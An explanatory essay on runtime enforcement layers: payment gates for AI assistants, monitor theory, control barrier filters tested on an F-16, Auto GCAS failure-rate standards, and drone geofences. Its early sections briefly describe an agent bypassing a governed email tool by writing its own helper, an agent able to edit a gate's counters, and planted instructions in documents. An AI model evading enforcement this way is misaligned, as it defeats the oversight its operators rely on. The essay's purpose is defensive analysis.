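# Runtime enforcement for autonomous systems, and where its rules come from

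## What an enforcement layer does and what it takes as given

Runtime enforcement checks a system's actions while the system runs, and stops or changes any action that would break a rule. Firewalls and operating systems have worked this way for decades. Engineers use it when they cannot establish beforehand how a system will behave. The system may be too complex to analyse in full, or the same task may produce different actions on different runs, as with AI agents that run on language models. Runtime enforcement comes with mathematical guarantees, but these only cover compliance with a given rule, which has to come from outside the enforcement layer.

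Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that sends email and moves money for a user, with a rule that caps the total sent to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is $500, and a supplier has already received $300 today when the user asks the assistant to pay another invoice for $250. The assistant's language model produces a request for a $250 transfer to the supplier. Before any money moves, the request goes to a separate program, the gate, which keeps a running total for each recipient and each day. The gate calculates that the transfer would bring the total to $550, above the cap, and returns "block", so the bank receives nothing. If the invoice had been for $150, the gate would have returned "allow", the transfer would have gone out, and the running total would now be $450. Ray's gate can also substitute a different action, such as a transfer of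 $200.

The gate did an addition and a comparison. Somebody else set the limit at $500, made it daily, and decided that it should cover the total per recipient rather than, say, the total leaving the account.

The gate is one kind of enforcement layer. An enforcement layer is any component outside an autonomous system that can stop or change the system's actions before they take effect. The specification is the rule that defines which behaviour is allowed, in a form the layer can apply. Enforcement layers come in roughly three families.

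The payment gate is an enforcement engine, which is software that checks each proposed action against written rules and returns a decision such as allow or deny.

A control barrier is a mathematical limit on control commands that keeps a physical system inside a chosen set of states. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) applies a close relative of the standard enforcement designs to a car's cruise control. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the one in front. It starts 95 metres back, and its faulty controller issues commands that would eventually close the gap to under 10. The enforcer holds the first command to accelerate for about 0.3 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 metres. At nine seconds, with the gap down to 79 metres, it discards another command to accelerate. Shortly afterwards it inserts a command to slow down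 that the controller never issued, since a car that receives no new command keeps moving and refusing commands would not have been enough.

A policy perimeter limits where a system may go or what it may reach, whatever its goal. For example, an assistant without the bank password cannot make any payments, good or bad. An engine can also apply rules that depend on earlier actions, so a perimeter is cruder, but it needs very little information to work.

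### Prompts and penalties

Writing the cap into the assistant's instructions instead of using a gate makes a forbidden transfer less likely but can't guarantee that it is blocked, so it is not enforcement (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*). The model may misread the instruction, or an attacker may plant contrary instructions in a document that the assistant reads, and if the model then proposes the transfer, nothing stops it from reaching the bank. Checks inside the agent's own code have much the same weakness, since an agent that can write code can in principle write its way around them. Kaptein and colleagues still recommend prompts as one layer of defence, which seems right, because an assistant that rarely proposes bad transfers is better than one that the gate must often block.

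An enforcement layer is, by definition, outside the agent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation its main design principle for robots. The agent plans, and a separate layer determines whether and how the plan may proceed. Engineers can then test the layer alone, or change its rules for a new site, without changing the agent.

Enforcement in this sense also differs from punishment. Qin and colleagues credit Grossi and co-authors with the distinction between regimentation, which blocks a violation beforehand, and sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. Much of human law relies on sanctions. A bookkeeper with access to the company account can usually overpay a friend, but faces dismissal or prosecution for doing so. Sanctions need a party that the prospect of a penalty can deter, and they work best where somebody can make up for the loss. It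 is unclear whether penalties can deter a software agent, and nobody can make up for the harm that many collisions cause. Prevention needs neither condition, but the rule must give an answer at the moment of action, without anyone hearing an argument that a particular overpayment was justified.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors that flag violations, monitors that limit the damage after one occurs, and enforcers, which act before one occurs. Only enforcers can guarantee that no violation takes place.

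### The guarantee and its three ifs

The promise has the form of a conditional. Call a yes-or-no question on which a rule depends a predicate; "does this email contain personal data?" is one, and "would this transfer take the total above $500?" is another. Then:

> If every relevant action passes through the layer, and the layer reads the predicates correctly and can stop the action, then no run of the system violates the given specification.

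Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove a theorem of this form for AI agents. Every run obeys the policy if three conditions hold: the safeguard accepts only actions that pass its checks, passing the checks implies permission under the policy, and the records the safeguard reads match what the components actually did. Most real failures of enforcement layers occur because one of these conditions does not hold.

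The first condition is mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the layer. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own helper function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that the rules govern. The gate on the official tool still works, but emails sent through the helper never reach it. The problem is older than AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers the rule that a program must send no messages after it has read a file, and points out that the rule is only as good as the list of ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The condition covers only relevant actions. In Alglave and Cousot's theorem, the steps of users and of the environment lie outside the safeguard's control, so if the user logs in to the bank and sends the supplier $5,000 by hand, the assistant's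 gate has not failed.

The second condition excludes bad information. Even the cap depends on a clock to determine when each day begins. Alglave and Cousot give a less obvious case. An agent helping a woman called Oma to renew her passport checks her draft and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field, and nothing records the edit. A guard that reads only the agent's records has the same information whether or not Oma edited the draft, so it must return the same answer in both situations. If it accepts both, it is wrong about the edited draft, and if it refuses both, it is wrong about the unedited one. Alglave and Cousot prove more generally that a guard can accept all the acceptable cases and no others only if its observations distinguish every pair of situations that call for different decisions. More computation over the same records does not help, but a service that reports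 edits does. Some predicates, including the one about personal data, may have no exact test, in which case a model has to judge them with some rate of error.

An enforcement layer must also be able to stop the action. A program that reads the bank's log of completed transfers meets the first two conditions but cannot prevent a transfer, because the log records it only afterward. Schneider gives a subtler example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the limit is counted in program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program stops the steps. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the program cannot alter the monitor. If the assistant can edit a gate's running totals, it can get past the gate.

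These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Over 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer that Qin and colleagues built intercepted about 96 percent of unauthorised actions. This result is compatible with the conditional claim, and it means that at least one condition had failed whenever an unauthorised action got through.

### Which rules a layer can enforce

Any enforcement layer can be judged on soundness, which means it lets through no behaviour the specification forbids, and transparency, which means it leaves allowed behaviour unchanged. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks every payment is sound and one that allows every payment is transparent. Whether a rule permits both at once depends on whether a violation of it happens at an identifiable moment.

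A safety property is a rule whose every violation an observer could recognise at some definite moment, after which nothing can repair it. The daily cap is one. Once $550 has gone to the supplier, no later restraint undoes the breach. In symbols, let $P$ be the set of runs that the rule allows, where a run is a sequence of actions, possibly endless. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n \;\, \forall y : \; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

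where $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of the run $x$, and $y$ is any way of carrying on from there. Every forbidden run has a finite opening stretch that is already beyond rescue.

Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the current run so far. If that run violates the rule, the monitor must halt it even if a later action would repair the violation, because the program may stop before taking that action. The monitor therefore also rejects runs that would have ended up satisfying the rule, unless the rule is one whose violations can never be repaired. Those rules are the safety properties. Such a monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, including the rule about waiting times.

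The result also means that a monitor cannot enforce rules that compare one run with another. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information. Monitors described as preventing leaks enforce some stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file.

In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that Schneider's limit does not apply to every kind of monitor, although many people in computer security had assumed it did. They studied edit automata, abstract monitors that can suppress a program's action and insert it again later. The program continues as if the action had gone through, while the monitor holds back that action and any that follow until the whole sequence so far complies with the rule, and then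 releases them together. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and many other properties.

These monitors still cannot enforce every rule. For example, a rule might require a program to eventually close every file it opens. A program that always opens the next file before closing the previous one obeys this rule, but its files are never all closed at once, so the monitor would wait forever for that to happen.

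Another rule for the payments assistant is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. This is not a safety property, because however long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation may still come. An edit automaton can easily enforce the rule by holding the payment in a buffer until the assistant issues the confirmation, then releasing the payment followed by the confirmation. If the assistant never issues the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment.

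Ray proves that a gate in front of an irreversible payment cannot do this. The gate must allow or block the payment before it can determine whether the assistant will confirm afterward. If the assistant pays and then confirms, the run complies, so transparency requires the gate to allow the payment. If the assistant pays and never confirms, the run breaks the rule, so soundness requires the gate to block it. Allowing the payment therefore makes the gate unsound, and blocking it makes the gate non-transparent. Replacing the payment with something different alters a compliant run, while replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the original problem. Choosing at random doesn't help either. Ray also proves, more generally, that gates of this kind enforce only safety properties, and among those only the ones whose state the gate can track.

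So the two results disagree only about whether the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues state that theirs assumes it can. A monitor cannot hold back an email until the program receives a reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. In the payment case, the buffer works if "confirmation" means a second command from the assistant. It fails if "confirmation" means a receipt that the supplier issues on getting the money, because the buffer would hold back the payment needed to produce the receipt.

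A designer who can't reverse a payment will probably change the rule to a safety property that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment without a prior confirmation". The specification then depends partly on what the gate can enforce. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule like this one always enforces the looser one too, but also blocks some behaviour that the looser rule allowed.

### Whether the rule is the right one

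Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people wanted. Every theorem above is about verification. Alglave and Cousot state that the application supplies the domain knowledge and the policy, which their framework neither constructs nor checks.

To validate a formal rule, Schneider suggests deriving its consequences, running it on scenarios, or building a prototype, and looking for results that conflict with the informal requirement. For example, if the assistant sends $500 to each of twenty recipients in one afternoon, the gate allows all twenty transfers and $10,000 leaves the account. Verification finds no fault, because the daily cap limits only the amount sent to each recipient. The cap has failed if its purpose was to contain a thief who has taken over the assistant, but it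 may be fine if it was meant to catch duplicate invoices. Even a basic check on a specification can be impossible to automate fully. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of rules forbids anything at all. Languages whose totals only rise can avoid this problem, given some further restrictions, and such a language is enough to express a daily cap.

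Validation checks that a rule matches what the people who wrote it wanted, but not whether they were the right people to decide or had good reasons. The user of the payments assistant may want a low cap as protection against fraud, while the bank that sets it may care more about its own liability, and a contractor whose wages stop at $500 a day had no say. A sound and transparent gate would enforce a rule from any of them equally well. Showing that an enforcement layer works, whether on a fighter jet or a payments assistant, therefore leaves open who supplied the rule and what justifies it.

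## Control barriers on an F-16: limits taken from physics and from pilots

A control barrier on a jet has to act early, restricting commands more tightly as the aircraft nears a limit. Unlike money in a blocked transfer, a jet keeps moving, and by the time it reached the edge of its permitted airspace it might have no room left to turn. In September 2024, engineers tested a control barrier on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base, with a pilot instructed to try to break through it. The rule it enforced came partly from physics and partly from decisions about how much risk to accept and how much control to leave with the pilot.

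### A car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the mathematics. Its state is the distance $d$ to the wall, and the command is the speed $v$ at which it approaches. Suppose for now that the car reaches any commanded speed instantly. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive wherever the car is allowed to be and negative everywhere else. Here $h = d$ works.

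A car that starts with $h \ge 0$ should keep $h \ge 0$ forever. Engineers call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. In principle it would be enough to stop $h$ from falling at the instant it reaches zero, but that means doing nothing until the bumper touches the wall. A control barrier function instead limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere in the allowed region:

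$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer picks. When $h$ is large it may fall quickly, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and $\dot h = -v$, the condition becomes $v \le 0.5d$, so the car may close at no more than half the remaining distance per second. At 20 m the limit is 10 m/s, so the car slows a command of 15 m/s to 10 but follows a command of 8 m/s unchanged. If the driver keeps commanding more than the limit, the car is about 12 m from the wall a second later, with a limit of about 6 m/s. After ten seconds it is 13 cm away, and the distance keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

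Software that corrects commands in this way is a safety filter. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the general version as a small optimisation problem, which a computer solves again at every control step:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\, \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the driver or autopilot, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the filter returns. The filter chooses the command nearest to $u_{\text{des}}$ that meets the condition, so it returns $u_{\text{des}}$ unchanged if that command already meets it.

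This rule is stricter than "do not hit the wall". The filter slows the car even if the driver meant to approach at 15 m/s and would have stopped a metre short. It is transparent only with respect to the speed limit the designer built from $h$ and $\alpha$.

### Brakes with a limit

Real cars cannot change speed instantly. Suppose the brakes can slow this one by at most 5 m/s². Speed is now part of the state, and the command is an acceleration. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/10$ metres, which at 15 m/s is 22.5 m. A car 20 m from the wall at that speed is still in the allowed region, because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but no command can stop it in time.

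The filter needs to defend a control invariant set, rather than the whole allowed region. From every state in a control invariant set, the system has commands within its real limits that will keep it inside. The allowed region, $d \ge 0$, is not control invariant, but the set with $d \ge v^2/10$ is, because a car in it can always brake hard enough to stop in time. At 20 m, the highest safe speed is about 14.1 m/s.

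The earlier rule of half the distance per second is unsafe with these brakes. At 60 m from the wall it permits 30 m/s, but stopping from that speed takes 90 m. The proof that the car never reaches the wall was correct, but it applied to a car that could change speed instantly.

The repair is to put the stopping distance into the function, so that $h = d - v^2/10$ while the car is moving towards the wall. If $a$ is the commanded acceleration, then

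$$\dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{5}\right).$$

Full braking, $a = -5$, gives $\dot h = 0$, which always satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter can always find a safe command. If the car is 20 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, then $h = 10$. Both $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ keep the car from hitting the wall, but the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² with $\alpha = 0.5$, while $\alpha = 1$ lets the driver hold the current speed a little longer.

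Physics determines the stopping distance, and therefore the boundary that no filter can move, but not $\alpha$, which sets how early the filter starts to interfere. Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between a gradual response that begins well inside the safe set and an abrupt one close to its edge. Even the 5 m/s² figure might not come purely from physics. It could be the most that the tyres can deliver, or the most that somebody thought passengers should have to tolerate.

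### Simulating a way out

The F-16 has no simple formula like the one for the car's stopping distance, and the usual method of computing the largest control invariant set becomes unworkable as the number of state variables grows. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models the aircraft with eight state variables: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor, which is the g-force on the pilot. Its filter, Guardrails, avoids the need for a formula for the set's boundary by using the backup set method, in which engineers choose an escape manoeuvre beforehand and the computer keeps simulating it in flight.

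From the current state, the computer predicts where the aircraft would go over the next $T$ seconds if it began the backup manoeuvre now. The state is safe if the predicted path stays within every limit and ends in the backup set, a small set of states that the aircraft can stay in indefinitely under the same manoeuvre. In symbols,

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\},$$

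where $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre, $h$ measures the margin to the limits, and $h_b$ is nonnegative in the backup set. The states with $h_I \ge 0$ make up the implicit safe set. Nobody ever writes down its boundary, since the computer only has to check one state at a time. The set is control invariant because the backup manoeuvre is itself a way of staying inside.

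For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the backup set is standing still short of the wall. A quadrotor drone, on which the group had earlier tested the method at over 100 km/h, can also stop. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so Guardrails uses a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. The turn takes the jet away from a fence, and staying level keeps it from crossing a floor or ceiling.

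The choice of backup manoeuvre affects how much freedom the pilot has, because a gentle manoeuvre makes the safe set smaller than physics requires. If the car's backup were half braking, stopping from 10 m/s would take 20 m instead of 10, and the filter would treat as unsafe many states from which the car could still stop easily.

Older systems leave the pilot alone until the last moment and then switch entirely to the backup. Guardrails mixes the two commands:

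$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I\}}.$$

At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the jet flies the backup manoeuvre. Far inside the set, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly control passes between them. For the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, full braking would leave 10 m to spare, so $h_I = 10$. With $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, $\lambda$ is about 0.37, and the car brakes at about 1.8 m/s² if the driver asks to hold speed.

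A blend is generally not the nearest safe command, so it gives up some transparency. With this formula $\lambda$ never quite reaches zero, although the change to the command is negligible far from the limits. But Guardrails does not require the derivatives of $h_I$, which take a lot of computation for a model with many variables. The safety proof is also short. On the boundary the jet flies the backup manoeuvre, which still works from every state there.

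### The flight tests

The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing control software. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues ran fourteen scenarios over five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot flew in all of them. To the group's knowledge, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

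The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g. Guardrails cut the command to 4 g, but the jet briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

For the altitude test, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and later tried to dive through the floor. The jet stayed within both limits, and $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, $\lambda$ dropped quickly. Near the limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter.

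In the fence test, the pilot flew straight at a line on the map, and Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the line. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, with $\lambda$ close to 1, but the jet held its course. The engineers placed this fence for the test, but public rules determine who may draw such lines over a city.

Later scenarios combined the limits. In one, the pilot turned hard at the fence while descending towards the floor, then pulled back sharply. Guardrails let the jet pull up but capped the pull at 4 g. In another, the pilot spent ten minutes trying to break the limits in various ways. The jet never crossed the fence or the floor, and again the only violations were small overshoots in load factor.

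These are good results for a filter facing deliberate attack, but fourteen is a small sample. The scenarios also took place thousands of feet up, which is sensible for a first trial but means that they did not test the filter close to real terrain.

Guardrails began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues acknowledge needs improving. They could have reduced the bobbing by handing control to the backup more decisively near the limits, but they gave high priority to keeping the pilot's authority there, a choice that the equations of flight don't determine.

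The 4 g limit also combines a fact about human bodies with a choice. High g-forces can make a pilot lose consciousness, but F-16 pilots often go well beyond 4 g. The limit affects the other limits too, because it determines how tightly the jet can turn. A level turn at load factor $n$ has radius $V^2/(g\sqrt{n^2-1})$, so a jet flying at 200 m/s needs a radius of about 1.05 km at 4 g and about 2.35 km at 2 g. With a 2 g limit, the jet would have to begin turning away from the fence much earlier, so some positions that are safe under the 4 g limit would become unsafe.

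### What the proof takes for granted

Like the guarantees for software monitors, this one depends on assumptions, including that the model of the aircraft is right. Guardrails treats the jet as a point with no wind acting on it, whose nose always points exactly along its path. It also treats the response to a load-factor command as a simple lag that cannot overshoot. The real jet did overshoot, which is why the load factor went past 4 g. Singletary and colleagues say an extra margin or a better model of the response would fix this.

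The model also leaves out changes in airspeed, because Guardrails does not control the throttle. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed. These did not break a fence or an altitude limit, so a jet could satisfy every limit in the specification and still lose speed dangerously. The group suggests preventing this with limits on pitch and on angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). It also points to earlier work, mostly on drones and legged robots, in which filters built on very crude models still gave practical guarantees for the full machine.

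The proof also assumes the aircraft's state is known exactly. Guardrails receives position, altitude and other state data from the aircraft's own systems, and if the altitude reading is 300 feet too high, a correctly computed command can still take the jet 300 feet below the floor. The simulation checks the predicted path only at separate points, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the path could in theory leave the allowed region between two of them. They describe extensions that allow for bounded errors by checking a tube of possible paths, which makes the safe set smaller.

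Finally, the backup manoeuvre has to work. The 180-degree turn assumes that the jet is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank, and that it will stay safe once it has turned round. The second assumption holds for a single straight fence, but in a closed box the jet would eventually reach the opposite side. The backup set would then have to be something else, such as a circle that fits inside the box.

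The proof requires only that the incoming commands vary smoothly enough with the state, so the pilot need not be human. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that the same aircraft has used infrared sensors to guide itself into intercept positions against another jet. The Guardrails tests give no direct evidence about supervising an autonomous pilot, which might reach states a human would not think to try.

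Interest in this approach, which Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance, nonetheless comes mainly from the need to supervise controllers that nobody can fully verify. Certification rules for commercial aircraft require evidence about any catastrophic failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can rarely produce that evidence for a neural network. They can instead verify the component that overrides the network, and they do not have to verify that component again whenever the network changes.

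The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for run-time assurance, F3269, which presents it as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions that are hard to certify with traditional methods. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition covered unmanned aircraft that switch to a backup controller, and the second allowed for filters. F3269 provides an architecture and a way to derive requirements for its parts, but it doesn't specify an altitude floor or the size of a safety margin.

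### Auto GCAS and the order of its duties

The US Air Force has flown the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the jet would take in an automatic recovery and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would enter a safety buffer around the terrain, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. This is the same idea as the implicit safe set, except that Auto GCAS switches from the pilot's commands to the recovery instead of blending the two.

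In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues give the collision avoidance system's requirements, in order of precedence, as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Shapiro explains them in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article. Doing no harm means the system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the jet or pilot, or create a dangerous situation. Not interfering means pilots can still fly low, drop weapons, dogfight and keep close formation.

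The order of the requirements has practical effects. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The designers accepted the lack of protection in those conditions. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the whole system off. An enforcement layer that its user can turn off gives a weaker guarantee than one that always runs, but Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust and that the order of the requirements proved critical to acceptance. One pilot in a study of the system suggested that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A system that activated earlier would prevent more crashes on paper, but it might have prevented fewer in practice if false recoveries had led pilots to turn it off.

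Pilots also determined the timing. The jet's speed, dive angle and bank determine the last moment at which a 5 g pull would clear the ground, but not how long before that moment the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and speeds, began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From these results the designers concluded that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

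This seems a reasonable way to find a limit that pilots will accept, since the evidence came from expert pilots who are themselves subject to the rule. But that evidence was about the comfort of alert pilots, while the system exists largely for pilots who are unconscious or disoriented. An earlier recovery would be safer for an unconscious pilot and would interrupt nothing. Auto GCAS applies the same timing to both, so the preferences of alert pilots determine the margin that unconscious pilots get.

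The 5 g recovery was also a design choice. The designers used one manoeuvre that they could verify in advance and that matched how pilots already train, rather than computing the best escape for each situation. Hobbs and colleagues say the manoeuvre's familiarity contributed to pilots' strong approval of the system.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division says that Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In 2016 the U.S. Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, states in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it could prevent 98 percent of deaths in which an F-16 pilot flies into the ground.

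The individual saves look solid. The student's flight in 2016, for example, is on video. But a count of saves is an incomplete measure of overall benefit, because it leaves out how many hours the equipped jets flew, how many crashed anyway, and how often a recovery got in a pilot's way. An earlier study of the system had a similar gap. The Air Force halted the programme after the system first worked in the early 1990s. Shapiro describes how Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003 and found that the data in the earlier study had no denominators. Once Mapes added flying hours, the case for the system became clear.

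### Acceptable failure rates for light aircraft

Civil aviation needs those rates because a regulator has to decide how often a safety system may fail. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes rates for light single-engine aircraft. It keeps the three military requirements and attaches a number to each. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy.

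| Failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Activates too early or needlessly, without creating danger | 1 in 1,000 when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains; up to 1 in 10 when flying continuously at minimum clearance |
| Tries to avoid the ground and fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| Activates wrongly and creates a risk of collision | 1 in 10,000 near airports; 1 in 100,000 en route |

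LeClair and colleagues took most of these figures from FAA guidance for the systems that keep airliners from hitting each other. To judge whether a system improves safety overall, they use a risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 is an improvement. The numerator includes collisions the system is not designed to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes.

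Suppose a fleet would suffer 100 collisions without the system. Version A cannot prevent 10 of them, fails to prevent another 8 that it could have, and causes 2 new ones. Version B also cannot prevent 10, but it fails to prevent only 2 others and causes 8. Both versions result in 20 collisions, a risk ratio of 0.2. The proposed limits treat the two versions very differently, because failures that create a danger must be ten to a hundred times rarer than failures to remove one. LeClair and colleagues call creating a danger "a completely different situation philosophically" and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where a safety system caused accidents.

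They are not obviously right. A passenger who only wants to survive the flight has no reason to prefer version A, since the total risk is the same. One might still prefer it, believing that killing people who were in no danger is worse than failing to save people who were, or that manufacturers bear more responsibility for crashes their equipment causes. LeClair and colleagues add a more practical reason, that flawed safety systems may erode public trust. Any of these reasons could justify the stricter limit, but none of them comes from physics or the risk ratio.

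The figure of one failure in 1,000 flight hours makes sense only as the rate at which Auto GCAS is faulty or unavailable, which causes deaths only when the aircraft is also heading for the ground. If Auto GCAS let an aircraft hit the ground that often, the rate would be ten times the existing rate of fatal accidents in poor visibility for light single-engine aircraft, which FAA guidance quoted in the study puts at about one in 10,000 flight hours. Elsewhere the study uses the same figure for a different quantity, the chance that a recovery fails once it has begun.

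Showing that a system meets the limits is also difficult. LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental version for 61 hours and found few needless activations, but that is too short to establish a rate of one in 1,000. They accept that flight tests alone will probably not be enough and call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) ran such simulations on a version of the NASA software used in those flights, in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. The software protected the aircraft in 98.5 percent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then applied it to recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, over 3,000 hours in all, to see when it would have taken over. It would have done so needlessly in more than 30 percent of the flights, mostly near airports. That is nearly one needless activation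 per flight hour, while the loosest proposed limit is one per ten hours. This version might be nearly ready for use if preventing collisions came first, but it is far from ready under the military order of priorities.

Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning. Later activation would probably reduce the nuisance but also give less protection, and the right balance may not be the one that suits fighter pilots. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider activation 4 to 10 seconds before the last chance to recover acceptable, whereas the F-16 designers settled on 1.5 seconds. Under LeClair and colleagues' proposal, a manufacturer would write the detailed standard for its own system, and the FAA would decide whether to accept it. The pilot could still disconnect the system in flight, but the passengers, whose lives depend on the same margin, could not.

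## Location limits for drones and driverless cars: who draws the map

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that software compares with a vehicle's position. The fence in the F-16 tests also needed a model of how the jet flies, but most geofences are much simpler policy perimeters, with nearly the whole rule contained in the map. For more than a decade, the drone maker DJI blocked its own drones from flying in areas it chose, and in January 2025 it removed those blocks in the United States. California has moved in the opposite direction with driverless cars. Since July 2026, a police officer or emergency dispatcher there has been able to order them out of an area while they are on the road.

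### Position, map and action

A geofence consists of a position estimate, a map of zones, and an action at the boundary. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, describes DJI's version. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. If the drone was in or near a zone, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter.

Suppose the GPS reading can be wrong by up to 10 metres. A drone that refuses to fly only when the reading falls inside a zone may already be 10 metres inside it. The maker can fix this by enlarging every zone by 10 metres, but the drone will then sometimes refuse when it is up to 20 metres outside the original zone. The margin makes enforcement sound but less transparent. No sensible margin helps if somebody jams the GPS signal or broadcasts a false one.

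The map can also be out of date. If a wildfire starts this morning and the drone last downloaded its map yesterday, the software will enforce its map correctly and still let the drone fly into the firefighters' airspace.

Enforcement at the boundary fails if the user can disable it, and it can also take the wrong action. A drone on the ground can safely refuse to start its motors, but a driverless car that stops inside an area an official has just closed remains in the way. Schneider studied monitors that can only halt a program, and such a monitor could not enforce an order to leave.

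### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced its zones in 2013, when there were few formal rules for drones. DJI (2025) describes them as a voluntary safety feature to prevent accidental flights near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. An update in late 2015 used FAA data to add temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and over stadiums during events.

The same update let users unlock some of the zones after registering with a phone number and a credit card. Some people had good reasons to fly there. Leswing gives the example of an airline that uses drones to inspect its aircraft, and reports that 71 percent of government approvals for commercial drone use involved DJI hardware. A drone that has only its position and the map can't distinguish the airline's inspector from a hobbyist in the same spot. The guard that had no access to Oma's edit to her passport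 draft had the same problem. Unlocking gave the drone another piece of information, but a phone number and a credit card do not show that the FAA has approved a flight.

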